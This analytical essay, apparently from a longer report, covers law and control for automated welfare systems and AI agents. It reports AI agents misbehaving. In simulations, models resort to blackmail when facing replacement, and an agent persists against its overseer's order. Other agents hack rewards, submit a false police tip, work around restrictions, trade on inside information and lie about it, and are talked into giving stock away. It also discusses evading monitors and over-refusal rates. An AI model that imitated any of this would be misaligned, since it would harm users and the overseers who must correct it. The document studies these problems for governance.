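When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, points out that going back was also a decision. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why we hold AI to a higher standard than people. Comparing the model with caseworkers matters as much as comparing Waymo's crash record with that of human drivers. Amsterdam deserves credit for making the comparison, since few agencies test their caseworkers for bias before replacing them.

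Software is also easier to test and correct. An auditor can run a model on a whole year's applications, change one characteristic and see how the scores change. Caseworkers can't repeat their decisions this way, and the city admitted that the labels they gave to past cases depended partly on subjective interpretation. Two people with identical applications might therefore get different results depending on who read them.

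But Smart Check was worth using only if it outperformed the caseworkers, and in the pilot it didn't. A biased model also affects every applicant in the city, while a biased caseworker affects only their own cases, and a colleague may catch the mistake. Amsterdam could have kept the audit and used it to improve its caseworkers' decisions. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. It could also have investigated a random sample of applications, which would have shown how often problems occur without relying on caseworkers' suspicions.

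De Zwart suggested using the technology to find people who are entitled to benefits but haven't applied. This seems a much better place for a welfare office to start, because if the model makes a mistake, someone gets an unnecessary letter offering help.

### What the law requires

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Under this framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, agencies would explain the process in plain language, and independent experts could examine the algorithms. The report also recommended that the successor to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal publish important first-level decisions, which would make them harder to ignore.

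The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations fully or in principle, but it committed only to considering a legal framework for automated decision-making, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. BTW Media reports that this work was still under way in March 2026. From 10 December 2026, changes to Australia's Privacy Act require organisations, including federal agencies, to disclose in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they automate. People can then learn that a computer may be involved, but they gain no new right to challenge the result. Their main protection is still the ordinary rule that an agency must act within the law.

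The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bans fully automated decisions with serious effects, unless an exception applies, such as a national law with suitable safeguards. A person's sign-off may not be enough to avoid the ban. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Smart Check's three human steps would probably have kept it outside the ban, provided employees really questioned its flags.

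Under the EU's AI Act, systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits count as high-risk. Agencies and developers must manage risks, use suitable training data, provide human oversight and register the systems. People can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

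*Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (Bagchi, 2025) says that compulsory registration would improve on the voluntary Dutch national algorithm register. But entries also have to be kept accurate. Amsterdam last changed its Smart Check entry in September 2025, two years after the pilot, and left in the claim that the model was better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate.

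The AI Act would probably cover Smart Check but not Robodebt, because the Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, such as Robodebt's rule of dividing a year's income by 26. A European agency that copied Robodebt would still have to comply with the GDPR and national welfare law, but it could avoid the AI Act's duties by using a cruder system.

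## Language-model agents under company rules

Under Robodebt, people had to fight the agency whose software had miscalculated their income. Jake Moffatt had a similar but smaller dispute with Air Canada over its website's chatbot. On 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduced fare within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy, stated on a page the chatbot had linked to, ruled out claims after the journey.

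Air Canada told a small claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. One of its employees had admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Christopher Rivers (2024) called the airline's argument "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

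The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Two arithmetic errors in the decision left Moffatt C$20 short. The award is trivial for an airline, but other passengers who relied on the same answer could make the same claim.

Sookman (2024) describes the ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as an incremental step from earlier law about pre-programmed tools. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the chatbot may have given only scripted answers. The type of chatbot matters to the company, though not to the customer. An airline can correct a scripted answer once, but a language model writes a new answer each time and may get the same question right one day and wrong the next.

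Air Canada's chatbot only gave information, but a language-model agent acts through tools such as email, payments or code. If it gets a refund rule wrong, it may issue the refund before anyone notices the mistake.

### Claudius the shopkeeper

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and named the agent Claudius. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, set prices, order stock and talk to customers on Slack, the office messaging system. Anthropic's *Project Vend* explains that it also kept notes, because the shop's full history was more text than it could process at once.

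The shop lost money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that employees talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value, and that it had what The Decoder calls an identity crisis. Claudius could do the individual tasks, such as finding suppliers, but it had trouble refusing requests. Developers train these models to be helpful, and Claudius was always talking to the person who wanted the discount, without the owner who would lose the money in the conversation.

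In the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and opened shops in New York and London. It gave Claudius better tools, including payment links that let it collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as a manager to put more pressure on Claudius to perform. The business became profitable, and weeks with negative margins largely stopped.

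Anthropic changed the models, the tools and the management at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each change helped. But *Project Vend*, a summary of the second phase, says that procedures and price checks did more than pressure from the manager. This is plausible because payment in advance protects the shop however persuasive the customer is, whereas a customer who can persuade Claudius may also be able to persuade its manager, Seymour Cash.

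The agents remained confused about roles and authority. According to *Project Vend 2*, when an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Claudius also mistook a discussion about what to name the chief executive agent for an election, and nearly replaced that agent, Seymour Cash, with a member of staff.

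Wall Street Journal reporters, who tested the shop in their newsroom, produced an official-looking document in which the company's board suspended Seymour Cash's authority to approve decisions and halted all for-profit sales. After some discussion, the two agents accepted it, and everything in the shop became free.

A new human shop assistant could also fall for a forged letter, but they would know who hired and paid them and could call that person to check. Claudius learned nearly everything about the company from messages, which anyone in the newsroom could write.

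### Eight successes in a row

Companies that want to use such agents for customer service need to know how often they follow the rules. τ-bench, a benchmark that the software company Sierra published in 2024, became a model for measuring this. The agent works for a fictional shop or airline. It receives a written policy, which covers matters such as which tickets customers may change, and tools for reading and altering a database of orders or bookings. A second language model plays the customer, with instructions that the agent cannot see. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one a correct agent would have left.

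The test then repeats each task several times, because a language model may act differently on each attempt. Programmers often ask whether a model succeeds at least once in k attempts, which makes sense if they can throw away the failures. A company can't throw away a customer. τ-bench therefore also reports the chance that all k attempts succeed. If an agent has a 90% chance of success each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is:

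0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, or 43%

The calculation assumes that every task is equally difficult. Suppose instead that the agent always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth. Its average is still 90%, but it succeeds in all eight attempts on 90% of the tasks. An agent with a 90% average can therefore have anywhere from a 43% to a 90% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. If the errors are random, a company can catch many of them with a second attempt or an independent check. If they occur on the same task every time, a second attempt by the same agent will repeat the mistake, but an engineer can find it and correct it for every customer.

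In Sierra's original tests, agents running GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded less than half the time. In the shop, they succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Newer models do far better, and it has become harder to say what the right answer is. In one airline task from a later version, a customer had a cheap ticket, and the policy did not allow changes to it. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that the customer could pay to upgrade the ticket and then change it. This counted as a failure because the answer key expected a refusal. Many airlines would welcome that solution from an employee, while others would call it a loophole. The written policy didn't settle whether it was acceptable, just as traffic law doesn't settle how long a van must block the road before a driver may cross a solid line.

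τ-bench's database check also misses some mistakes. Air Canada's chatbot made a false statement about a refund without altering any booking, and an agent that did the same on τ-bench could still leave the database in the correct state. The benchmark's simulated customers are also less inventive than the newsroom journalists who tried to empty an agent-run vending machine.

### When the target conflicts with the rule

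An agent on τ-bench gains nothing by breaking the policy, whereas employees often gain by breaking company rules because their employers give them targets. In the 2010s, for example, staff at the American bank Wells Fargo were under pressure to meet sales goals and opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for.

A benchmark from December 2025 measures "outcome-driven constraint violations", in which an agent breaks a legal, ethical or safety rule to reach a performance target. For example, a scenario might ask an agent to get nearly all deliveries to customers on time when it can do so only by ignoring drivers' rest breaks. Each scenario has two versions. In one, the instructions effectively order the agent to break the rule, while in the other they only press it to reach the target, so any violation is the agent's own idea. This separates excessive obedience from cutting corners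 on the agent's own initiative, two problems a company would deal with differently. Depending on the model, violations occurred in anywhere from almost none to more than half of the scenarios, and the most capable models did not reliably have the lowest rates.

Such a wide spread suggests that training matters a great deal. It also means that a company that switches to another supplier's model can't assume its agent will still behave well.

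Other tests simulate an emergency. In 2025 Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail and other misconduct in up to 96% of runs in simulated offices where it faced replacement or conflicting goals, according to The Jerusalem Post. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Its newer simulations test for less dramatic misconduct, such as altering records, hiding a code change or mislabelling a transcript. These simulations are more useful to an employer because the misconduct resembles what auditors already look for in people.

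In another simulation, Claude disobeyed for a reason many people would approve of. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reports that Claude warned the leadership of a fictional Anthropic that a new model seemed to have failed a safety test. When a simulated version of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the warning and told it to stop, Claude kept raising the alarm and helped an employee blow the whistle. A human employee who did this might deserve legal protection. But someone who forged the evidence of a failed test might get the same help from Claude, so it is risky to let an agent decide when to disobey.

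### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and indicated that it might have information on one of them, though it had none. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached a detective. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model submitted the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

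Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days after notifying the police. It describes models that ran commands on somebody else's server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and got around the limits of a browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judges that the cases had minimal impact and calls most of them "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task.

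Waymo's cars did the opposite during the San Francisco blackout, when they stopped at dark junctions and waited for an answer. A stopped car blocks the street, so it is hard to say how cautious the software should be. The choice is much easier for an agent filling in forms, because stopping to ask delays the result a little but doesn't block anyone else.

The Philadelphia case doesn't quite fit the description of persistence, because no restriction stood in the model's way. The model did roughly what Anthropic had asked. Anthropic set it to work on random real websites, and it did not recognise that it shouldn't practise on a form about a murder. Any sensible temporary worker would have known this. The police rely on people having that judgment, and on few of them taking the trouble to invent a tip and risk prosecution. An agent can fill in a thousand forms overnight at little cost, so police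 who have managed with only occasional false tips may need much better filters.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic did not say how many incidents there were or how many transcripts it had reviewed, so nobody outside the company can calculate a rate. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring tools worked reliably. It says the tools blocked every case in the report. The tools needed to pass that test, but it was an easy one because the engineers already knew about those cases.

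### Cheating that spreads

One misbehaving agent is a manageable problem if it doesn't change how the others behave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether it does in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or tailor their code to them. An agent that could not finish the task properly was supposed to stop and explain why. Agents that cheated wrote code that passed the faulty test anyway.

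In many of the experiments, the agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. The results below are for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used most.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
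| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, and a teammate's warning in the team chat | 82% |
| A cheat with no label, and the same warning | 20% |

The figures come from separate experiments with slightly different set-ups, so small differences between rows mean little. The large differences are hard to dismiss. An agent that almost never cheated on its own nearly always did so after seeing a colleague cheat without being punished.

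Vaid suggests that the label may act as permission, or that the colleague's code may simply show agents how to pass. Both probably play a part. Permission explains why the label made such a difference to agents looking at identical code. It also helps explain why 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, while only 4 of 68 cheated in teams that had an empty record and no such sentence. But permission can't explain why a third of the agents cheated even when a reviewer had almost always rejected the cheat they saw.

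The agents had some reason to read the situation as they did, because their instructions prohibited cheating but the system rewarded it and failed every honest agent. Call-centre staff who are told to give thorough answers but are paid for short calls soon learn to keep calls short. The experiments are therefore partly a test of a badly run workplace, which an employer can improve. Vaid suggests that a system should label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

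Cheating also spread between neighbours in networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six others. Vaid planted one cheat in each network and left all the work unlabelled. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when the honest agents kept quiet, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat, as the table shows.

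The habit did not last long. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time if the same conversation continued, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, it cheated 39% of the time. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rule. Starting a new agent for each job therefore looks like an easy precaution.

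Models also differed in how they responded to one accepted cheat in the record. The share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated rose from 9% without it to 86% with it, while the share for gpt-5.6-terra rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, but this result may not apply to other Claude models or other kinds of cheating. Vaid cites a separate study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

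### Staged tests and ordinary work

A company can't use any of these tests to predict how often its own agents will break rules. Researchers build the scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, so a model that breaks the rules in half of them will do so far less often in normal use. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, reports that Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful model from 2026, detected attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's individual outputs.

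If an agent produced 200 completions a day and tried to get around a restriction in exactly 0.01% of them, it would do so about once every 50 days. A company with 10,000 such agents would have 200 attempts a day. The true rate is lower, and most attempts would probably be harmless, but the company would still need somebody to deal with them.

Tests can also make a model look better than it is. In the blackmail scenarios, models behaved worse when they judged the situation real than when they judged it a test, so a good score may partly reflect how well a model recognises tests. Project Vend, which used people instead of simulations, had a similar weakness. Anthropic's employees gradually stopped trying to trick the shop, and the journalists then found new ways to do it.

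Staged tests are better for comparing models and finding ways an agent can fail than for estimating how often it will fail. A company that sees an agent alter a record in a simulation has reason to protect its records, even if nobody knows how often the agent would do this at work. To estimate that rate, the company has to monitor real work, starting with tasks where mistakes do little harm.

### Controls borrowed from human staff

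Employers have always hired people they could not fully predict, and many of their controls work regardless of an employee's character. Kok Tin Gan, who runs the security firm NyxLab, argues in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that control is increasingly about what authority agents have and which actions require approval.

Limited authority carries over best from employees to agents, provided that the limit is enforced by software the agent can't change. If the shop's payment system had refused any price below cost, the forged board document would have had no effect. Limits designed for people still need adjusting, though. A clerk who may approve refunds of up to $50 can serve only so many customers in a day. An agent holding 1,000 conversations at once could refund $50,000 in a morning without exceeding that limit, so it also needs a cap on total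 refunds.

A second approval works if the second approver is unlikely to make the same mistake as the first. Suppose an agent lets through 5% of improper requests and a checker misses 5% of whatever it sees. If their errors are independent, only 0.25% of improper requests get past both. If the same requests fool both, 5% still do. This is a reason to be wary of a manager that runs on the same model as the agent it oversees, like Seymour Cash. But the AI reviewer in Vaid's experiment also ran on the same model as the agents that wrote the cheats, and it approved only 1 cheat in 172. The reviewer only had to decide whether a piece of code broke a written rule, and nobody was trying to persuade it. Seymour Cash had to weigh profits against unhappy customers and deal with forged instructions.

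Human approval is more independent, but people tire. If agents sent a supervisor 400 requests a day and each took a minute, reviewing them would take nearly seven hours, and the supervisor would soon start approving them without reading. One careless answer can let an unsafe action through, as it did with the remote assistant and the school bus in Austin. Companies should save human approval for actions that are costly or hard to undo, such as making large payments, deleting records or sending anything to the police.

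Logs of an agent's work are far more complete than records of an employee's work, but someone has to search them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, after an earlier search missed one of four cases in which models broke into real systems during tests. The first stage of the new search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. No human team could read that many, so the company had to rely on one of its own models to check the others.

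The threat of dismissal does not apply to agents. A shop can sack an employee who gives away stock, and the rest of the staff will hear about it. If an agent is too generous, the shop can change the agent's instructions, tools and limits, or switch to another supplier. Only the developer can retrain the model, and the developer may never learn of the problem unless the shop reports it.

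## The proposal that AI agents should obey the law

Threats of prison or dismissal don't deter software. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) concludes that developers should build agents that refuse to break important laws, even when the people they work for order them to. The paper is mainly about future agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer.

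Suppose such an agent is perfectly loyal to its user, or "principal" in legal terms. O'Keefe and colleagues call it an "AI henchman" if it cares about the law only because breaking it could get the principal into trouble. A henchman would still obey many laws, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. But it would break any law when the likely gain to the principal outweighed the risk. It could also be a better accomplice than a person. It would not testify in exchange for a lighter sentence, its owner could erase its memory, and it might hide a crime from the principal, who could then truthfully deny knowing about it.

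Most people would not want a criminal assistant, but some would like one that bent the law a little, so developers may lose customers by building in limits. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) recalls an old prediction that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe, and notes that the prediction has not come true.

Human employees only have to obey lawful instructions, and they are personally liable for crimes they commit on orders. A manager who wants a crime committed must therefore find somebody willing to take that risk. Replacing the employee with an AI agent that will break the law on orders removes this obstacle, and O'Keefe and colleagues want to restore it by designing agents to obey the law. They draw on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's point that a government can discourage speeding through design, by building speed bumps, as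 well as through fines. Because language models can read statutes and look up changes, the agent would not need a formula for every law, as it would under the attempts to encode road rules.

### Where lawsuits fall short

The obvious alternative is to make an agent's owner pay for the harm it causes. More than forty scholars debated this in Cambridge in August 2025, according to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). Some thought liability rules like those for employers would give companies enough reason to be careful. Others replied that insurers would pay most of the claims, so liability would make agents safer only if insurers could price the risk accurately or help reduce it. Insurance against hacking does not seem to have improved companies' security much. Few participants disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human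 officials.

O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner who will lose his sight without daily medicine. A warden who wants to punish him forges a doctor's note, and the medicine stops. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him under a federal statute, and the state will usually pay the damages. If the warden is an AI agent, the statute does not apply, because it covers only "persons". The medical staff are not liable because the agent deceived them, and in some states the government itself is immune, which leaves the prisoner with nobody to sue.

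Legislators could solve the problem of compensation by letting prisoners sue the state directly, which O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest. This would not save the prisoner's eyesight, but an agent that refused to forge the note would. O'Keefe and colleagues also consider the larger danger of a president who wants to become a dictator. Such a president needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse, but an administration staffed by AI henchmen would remove that protection.

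Governments could avoid these risks by not using AI agents at all. O'Keefe and colleagues are sceptical of a broad ban, because agents could improve public services and governments may need them to oversee other AI systems. For a job like prison warden, though, a ban looks sensible for now, because replacing the warden saves only one salary, which is small compared with the harm an unaccountable warden could do. For less sensitive government jobs, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes requiring proof that an agent obeys the law before it gets any power. The full article is much more tentative about what to require of private companies.

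### Duties without rights

At present, only people and organisations can break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues propose a new category, the "legal actor", which has legal duties but need not have any rights. The law already does the reverse with small children, who have rights but few duties. They argue that anything able to understand a rule and change its behaviour to comply can reasonably have a duty to comply. For example, we don't blame a knife for a stabbing, but we would expect a knife to retract its blade if it could detect a murder and do so.

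The historical precedent for duties without rights is slavery, which O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge and reject as a model. They leave open whether some future AI might deserve rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds less troubling precedents in entities that have legal obligations without being full legal persons, including some in Spain. But creditors can usually collect from such entities' property or from the people behind them. An AI agent has no money of its own and cannot be imprisoned, so it is fair to ask what placing a legal duty on it adds.

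Giving AI agents legal duties would fill a technical gap in liability law while leaving people to pay. An employer is automatically liable for an employee's wrong only if the employee has committed one. An agent with no duties cannot commit a wrong, so a victim has no basis for holding the company liable in this way. A statute could achieve the same result without creating a new kind of legal actor, by making companies liable for anything their agents do that would be unlawful for a human. That seems easier to pass, and it avoids the argument about personhood.

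Either version has to deal with intent. Many offences require a state of mind, such as knowing that a statement is false, and scholars disagree about whether software can have one. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that courts can't read human minds either, so they infer intent from circumstances. A court could assume that an agent "knows" whatever was in its instructions, or read the reasoning it wrote before acting. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, warn that this written reasoning often doesn't give the model's real reasons for acting.

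Another option is to drop the mental element. An agent would break the rule if it did the forbidden act when a reasonable person with the same information would have expected harm. The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police could then be judged without settling whether the model meant to deceive anyone, because a reasonable person would know that a false lead can waste detectives' time. This standard works well for deciding whether a design is acceptable, but it would be a poor basis for sending the model's user to prison, since the user may not have intended anything like this.

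### Law or a company's values

AI developers already give their models values. Critics object that a few companies should not choose values for everyone, and that they sometimes choose badly. In 2024, for example, Gemini, which Google had adjusted to show a wide range of people, produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. O'Keefe and colleagues think law has a better claim to limit what users can do, because elected legislatures make it and courts settle disputes about what it means.

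Kolt and colleagues, who include O'Keefe, place this proposal in a wider programme called legal alignment. Besides obeying legal rules, AI systems could use lawyers' methods of interpretation. If a developer tells a model to "respect privacy" and a user asks it to identify the person behind an anonymous social media account, the model could compare the request with earlier cases and consider the purpose of the developer's instruction. Systems could also have duties modelled on legal relationships. A financial assistant, like a trustee, might have to avoid conflicts of interest and ask before exceeding its authority.

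O'Keefe's *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure* (2022) presented an early version of the idea. One reader objected that an AI that followed human preferences would obey every good law anyway. This is true of an ideal AI that gave proper weight to everyone's preferences. But an agent that serves one customer has no such reason to protect other people, and the law exists largely to protect them.

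The law also allows a lot of harmful behaviour. Kolt and colleagues suggest that legal alignment could stop AI systems from colluding on prices if the law prohibits it. But two petrol stations whose separate programs learn to keep prices high may be breaking no law, so a program that always obeys the law could do the same. Kolt and colleagues therefore call legal alignment a "lower bound" on good behaviour.

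### Which laws, and whose interpretation

O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to obey some laws rather than all of them, but have not settled which ones. They give priority to the core of criminal law, constitutional law and the basic rules on injuring others. For example, they think obeying the law against murder matters far more than obeying the law against jaywalking.

It can be harder to settle what a law means than how important it is. An agent could rely on its own reading, but it might reach an odd interpretation and act on it thousands of times. It could instead predict how a court would rule, as American federal courts do when they apply unclear state law. The prediction would have to ignore improper influences, since an agent should not treat an act as lawful just because it expects to hide the evidence or bribe the judge. Courts also rarely rule on some of the rules that bind governments,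 so an agent would have few decisions on which to base a prediction.

This choice could have changed the outcome of Robodebt. An agent that predicted court rulings would probably have refused to calculate debts from averaged income, while one that deferred to its department's lawyers might have continued, since one of them had approved the method. O'Keefe and colleagues raise a similar problem in the United States, where the president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. Binding the branch's AI agents to those interpretations would let the president remove much of the protection, but exempting them would let software overrule an elected official's reading of the law. The proposal is most needed in government, but it will be weakest there until someone resolves this problem.

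Giving judges the final word creates another risk, because one mistaken ruling could change the behaviour of every agent at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of randomly chosen judges should hear such disputes first.

Countries' laws also conflict. Kolt and colleagues list several places whose law might apply, including where the developer, the user, the servers and the affected people are located. An agent that tried to obey all of these laws would have to follow the strictest country's law on every subject, so one government could restrict users everywhere. An agent should instead apply the rules courts already use to choose between legal systems. Location data and contracts can help it do this, though a task that affects people in ten countries will remain difficult.

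### Refusing, warning and reporting

O'Keefe and colleagues require an agent to refuse illegal acts, but not to report them. When the law is unclear, asking or warning the user is often better than refusing, because the user may know something the agent doesn't, such as that a photographer has licensed a picture. An agent building a website could look for a licence, ask the user about permission if it found none, and refuse only if the user told it to copy the picture regardless.

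Refusing halfway through a job can also cause harm. If an agent is moving a hospital's records and stops over a doubt about privacy law, doctors may be unable to find the records in either system. Robotaxi companies saw a similar problem when their cars stopped in front of fire engines. An agent should check for legal problems before it starts, and have a safe way to stop.

Reporting is the riskiest response, because an agent that contacts the police can get an innocent person investigated. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says that reporting serious wrongdoing to outsiders could be right in principle. But it says Claude should for now treat unauthorised reporting as essentially ruled out, because Claude's judgement is not good enough yet. This rule is sensible while agents still mistake forged documents for real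 ones.

### A simulated driver that makes room

Some researchers want to build legal limits into the calculation an agent uses to choose its actions. In *Normative active inference*, Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025) simulate a self-driving car with an emergency vehicle behind it. The car can cross a solid line to let the vehicle pass, or stay in its lane until the line becomes dashed.

Active inference is a theory from the life sciences in which an agent prefers some observations to others and picks the actions it expects to produce them. Constant and colleagues treat the law as a context that determines which preferences apply. The car does not stop caring about solid lines when it hears a siren. It has one ranking of outcomes for ordinary traffic and another for emergencies, and it estimates from what it observes which of them applies. It then gives each possible action a score:

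G = risk + ambiguity

Risk measures how far the expected outcomes are from the preferred ones, and ambiguity measures how unclear the car's observations would be. The car favours the action with the lowest score.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose there is no ambiguity, and the car's preferences in ordinary traffic are 0.9 for staying in its lane and 0.1 for crossing the line. In an emergency they are reversed. The risk of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its preference, so it is 0.11 for the preferred outcome and 2.30 for the other. If the car is 80% sure that there is an emergency, the scores are:

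stay: 0.8 × 2.30 + 0.2 × 0.11 = 1.86

cross: 0.8 × 0.11 + 0.2 × 2.30 = 0.55

The car should cross. If it were only 30% sure, it should stay, and the decision changes at 50%. If a designer takes solid lines more seriously and changes the preferences in ordinary traffic to 0.99 and 0.01, the car has to be about 68% sure before it crosses.

The method handles uncertainty about the facts, which a fixed ranking of rules does not. But the designer has already decided that emergency vehicles take priority over solid lines, and has chosen how sure the car must be. The method also borrows from an economic theory in which people follow a rule when doing so leaves them better off than breaking it. O'Keefe and colleagues do not want agents to have this attitude. The designer could make some outcomes so unattractive that no realistic benefit would outweigh them, but would still have to decide which ones.

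### Bad laws and tolerated breaches

Obedience to law is dangerous in a country with bad laws. The argument from legitimacy applies only to a democracy under the rule of law, so it gives no special reason to obey a dictator's decrees. O'Keefe and colleagues also propose only that agents refuse illegal orders, not that they carry out every legal one. A developer could add a rule against helping to persecute people, even where persecution is legal.

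This is a good answer when an unjust law permits or orders something terrible. It is less helpful when the law forbids something good, such as hiding a refugee from a murderous regime. Limiting the list to offences like murder, theft and fraud would help, since nearly every country prohibits them. But somebody has to draw up that list and decide which governments are legitimate, so a few people would still be choosing some of the values for everyone.

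Even good legal systems depend on some disobedience. Legislators often write rules more broadly than they expect officials to enforce them, and some breaches, such as civil disobedience, have led to better laws. Kolt and colleagues worry about AI systems that never resist the law. People's consciences and circumstances differ, so they disobey unevenly, but a million agents built on one model could all start enforcing a forgotten rule on the same day. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents should sometimes take legal risks. For minor rules, an agent could tell the user about the problem and let them decide, as a good accountant would. Little is lost if an agent never makes its own exceptions to laws against killing or fraud.

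Agents may also refuse too much. According to OpenAI, GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, refused between 85% and 99% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, depending on the test, but complied with only 71% to 85% of those it was supposed to accept. Developers often test with harmless requests that look suspicious, so mistaken refusals would be rarer in ordinary use. But illegal requests are also rare in most offices. If one task in 1,000 is illegal, and an agent refuses every illegal task and just 1% of the legal ones, about ten of every eleven refusals will be mistakes, and users would soon look for an agent that is less strict about the law.

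### How well models obey the law

To avoid illegal acts, an agent has to recognise them. O'Keefe and colleagues report that on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests from 2023, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time but recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. Models have improved a lot since then, and an agent that can search a legal database depends less on its memory.

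A model that knows the law may still break it. In an experiment that Kolt and colleagues cite, Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 trade shares for a fictional company. A manager told it that the company badly needed better results, and a colleague passed on a tip about a secret merger. Although the model had been told that trading on such information was illegal, it bought the shares in about three-quarters of the runs and then usually gave its manager a false reason. The experiment deliberately put the model under pressure, and GPT-4 is now very old. But newer models have also broken into real computer systems during tests, which would probably be a crime if a person did it knowingly.

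Kolt and colleagues find that most evaluations measure how well models do legal work, not whether they obey the law while doing other work. Existing tests of compliance tend to cover narrow areas, such as European data protection. The researchers call for tests in which agents act in realistic settings, people do the same tasks for comparison, and outsiders try to provoke violations. The human comparison would be especially useful because a violation rate that sounds bad might still be lower than the human rate. For example, an agent might break copyright law in 2% of website projects, while web designers do so in 10%.

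Kolt and colleagues suggest that a developer could have to present a safety case or obtain a certificate before its agent starts work in a high-risk field. Once the agent is in use, independent monitors could look for violations, and companies could report them. O'Keefe and colleagues add that law-abiding agents could refuse to deal with uncertified agents, and that courts could let people cancel contracts that an AI henchman had tricked them into.

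Hernandez Delgado thinks the legal side of the proposal is workable. Her main doubt is whether such tests can be trusted, since agents may obey the law during testing and break it later. The blackmail experiments support this concern, because models behaved worse when they judged the situation to be real. A certificate based only on tests before release would therefore be weak evidence that an agent will obey the law afterward.

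### What developers now ask of their models

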